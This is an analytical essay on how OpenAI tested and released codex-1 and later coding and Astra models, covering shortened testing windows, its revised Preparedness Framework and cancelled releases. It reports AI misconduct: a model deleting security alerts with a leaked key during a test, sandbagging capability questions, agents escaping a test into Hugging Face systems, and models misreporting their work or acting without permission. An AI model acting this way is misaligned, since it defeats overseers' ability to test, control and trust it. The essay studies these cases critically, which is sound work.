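OpenAI based its judgement that codex-1 posed no severe risk largely on its tests of o3. Reusing those tests saved time, but any weakness in the review of o3 carried over to Codex.

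On 11 April 2025, two weeks into the sprint, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut back its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model then under test as o3 and attributes the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

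City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some researchers inside OpenAI also said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. This is a concern for Codex because biology is the area where reusing o3's results makes the most sense.

The story relied on anonymous sources, and testers nearly always want more time. "Days" may also describe only the last stage of testing. OpenAI had some version of o3 for about four months before releasing it on 16 April, and the extensive tests in its system card would have been hard to fit into a few days.

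Even so, eight people is a lot for a story like this, and OpenAI didn't claim in its defence that testers had as long as before. City AM reports that the company pointed to automated tools and to tests on "near final" versions of its models. Automation lets a company run more tests in a day, but automated tests mostly cover dangers that someone has already thought of, and people need time to find new ones.

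The public had used o3 for 30 days by the time Codex came out, which gave users time to notice its more obvious faults. But ordinary use is a poor way to find out whether a model can help build a weapon.

### OpenAI's new rules

Four days after the story, OpenAI revised its rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company could now release better models "more often than ever" because improving a reasoning model took less training than before. It concludes that OpenAI needed "scalable" evaluations, tests it could repeat quickly for each release, plus occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests were still reliable.

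This is a sensible way to handle frequent releases, and it resembles what OpenAI did with Codex. But each release gets less individual scrutiny, so the safety review depends on how often the deeper studies happen.

In the framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has High capability if it would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm. At the Critical level, where a model could create a new kind of threat, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders, who also want the product released, can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees the leaders.

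The revision also made AI self-improvement its own category, so at least one of the risks French-Owen called "theoretical" was formally part of OpenAI's release decisions before he left.

In other respects OpenAI now promised less. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained further in dangerous fields such as bioengineering.

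That same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was much better at coding. It didn't publish a system card, saying GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. By that standard, the eight-page addendum for Codex was more than the company had to publish.

### Learning from a limited release

OpenAI also defends quick releases by arguing that it learns things from a cautious launch that it couldn't learn from internal tests. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company kept Codex offline at first "while we gathered early feedback".

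The lesson it describes is more about what customers wanted than about safety. Users told OpenAI that they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves how much access to give the agent. That is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that they could recognise a malicious web page, and OpenAI began offering access after only 18 days.

The chat tests in the same document are a better example. OpenAI's models did so well on its older tests for forbidden content that the scores were no longer very informative. OpenAI therefore wrote harder tests modelled on difficult conversations from real use, which it could not have done without releasing its models.

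Learning by release works only if the company can correct its mistakes. Codex ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could retrain the model or switch it off, although it couldn't recover a customer's stolen code. In July 2025, within two months of the Codex launch, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone would be able to download. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman's explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Altman wanted time for more safety tests and didn't yet know how long they would take. Mowshowitz called the delay "excellent and responsible behavior". So OpenAI was willing to delay a launch for more testing, at least when it couldn't undo the release.

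### Release decisions since Codex

By February 2026, a coding model needed far more safety work than codex-1 had needed. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier launch. It had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but decided that it could not rule this out after the model passed the warning thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks. On one benchmark, which uses simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for the previous Codex model.

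OpenAI had to correct its tests during the review. In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model kept trying similar workarounds without success. Reviewers with only a few days might not have had time to notice the flaw, fix the test and rerun it.

OpenAI describes the safeguards for this launch as the result of a "months-long" effort. They included monitoring of users' requests and identity checks for people who often did risky security work. Some of the safety training followed the method OpenAI had used for the previous model, so the company evidently didn't start from scratch when GPT-5.3-Codex was ready. Two outside organisations, Irregular and Apollo Research, also tested near-final versions. This review is much better than the one OpenAI described for codex-1, but OpenAI's account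 doesn't show how many days anyone had with the model.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain the most capable models. Isolation had been one of the main safeguards for Codex. It was probably adequate for codex-1, a much weaker model, but OpenAI can no longer count on it to make up for gaps in testing.

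OpenAI released models quickly despite the pause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra later that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, soon afterwards. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

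OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but cancelled the release on 28 September after the model failed its safety review. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

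The dishonesty resembles codex-1's false claims to have finished tasks, which OpenAI had tried to train out. OpenAI launched codex-1 in 2025 after reducing that problem but not eliminating it, whereas in 2026 it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. That is a real change, although Astra was also far more capable, so the same fault could do more damage.

### Longer review, or stricter conditions?

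Most of these changes make release conditional on passing a review. They don't guarantee reviewers any particular amount of time.

The argument from speed assumes that the launch date won't move. If a bad result can stop a launch, reviewers with 14 days are in a much stronger position than if the product will ship on day 15 regardless. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will stop a launch at a late stage. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

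Stopping delayed customers' access to a better model by only about a month, however, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement, reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, though, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, so the old problem evidently remained even though they had passed the review.

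A strict condition also can't make up for weak tests. The less time reviewers have, the more likely a dangerous model is to pass. Models may also distort the test results. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release.

One proposal would lengthen review by starting it earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reviewers would then be involved well before there was a finished model or a launch date. But OpenAI calls full safety cases, the rigorous arguments used in industries such as aviation, an "aspirational north star", so the proposal is still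 mostly an ambition.

Outside pressure has also grown. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained to the Financial Times that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. By May 2026, OpenAI was publishing a separate framework explaining how its practices fitted California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI (OpenAI, 2026).

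Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six American companies, including OpenAI, had also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. Auditors could make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, but they would give reviewers more time only if those rules set a minimum testing period or if the auditors could delay a launch.
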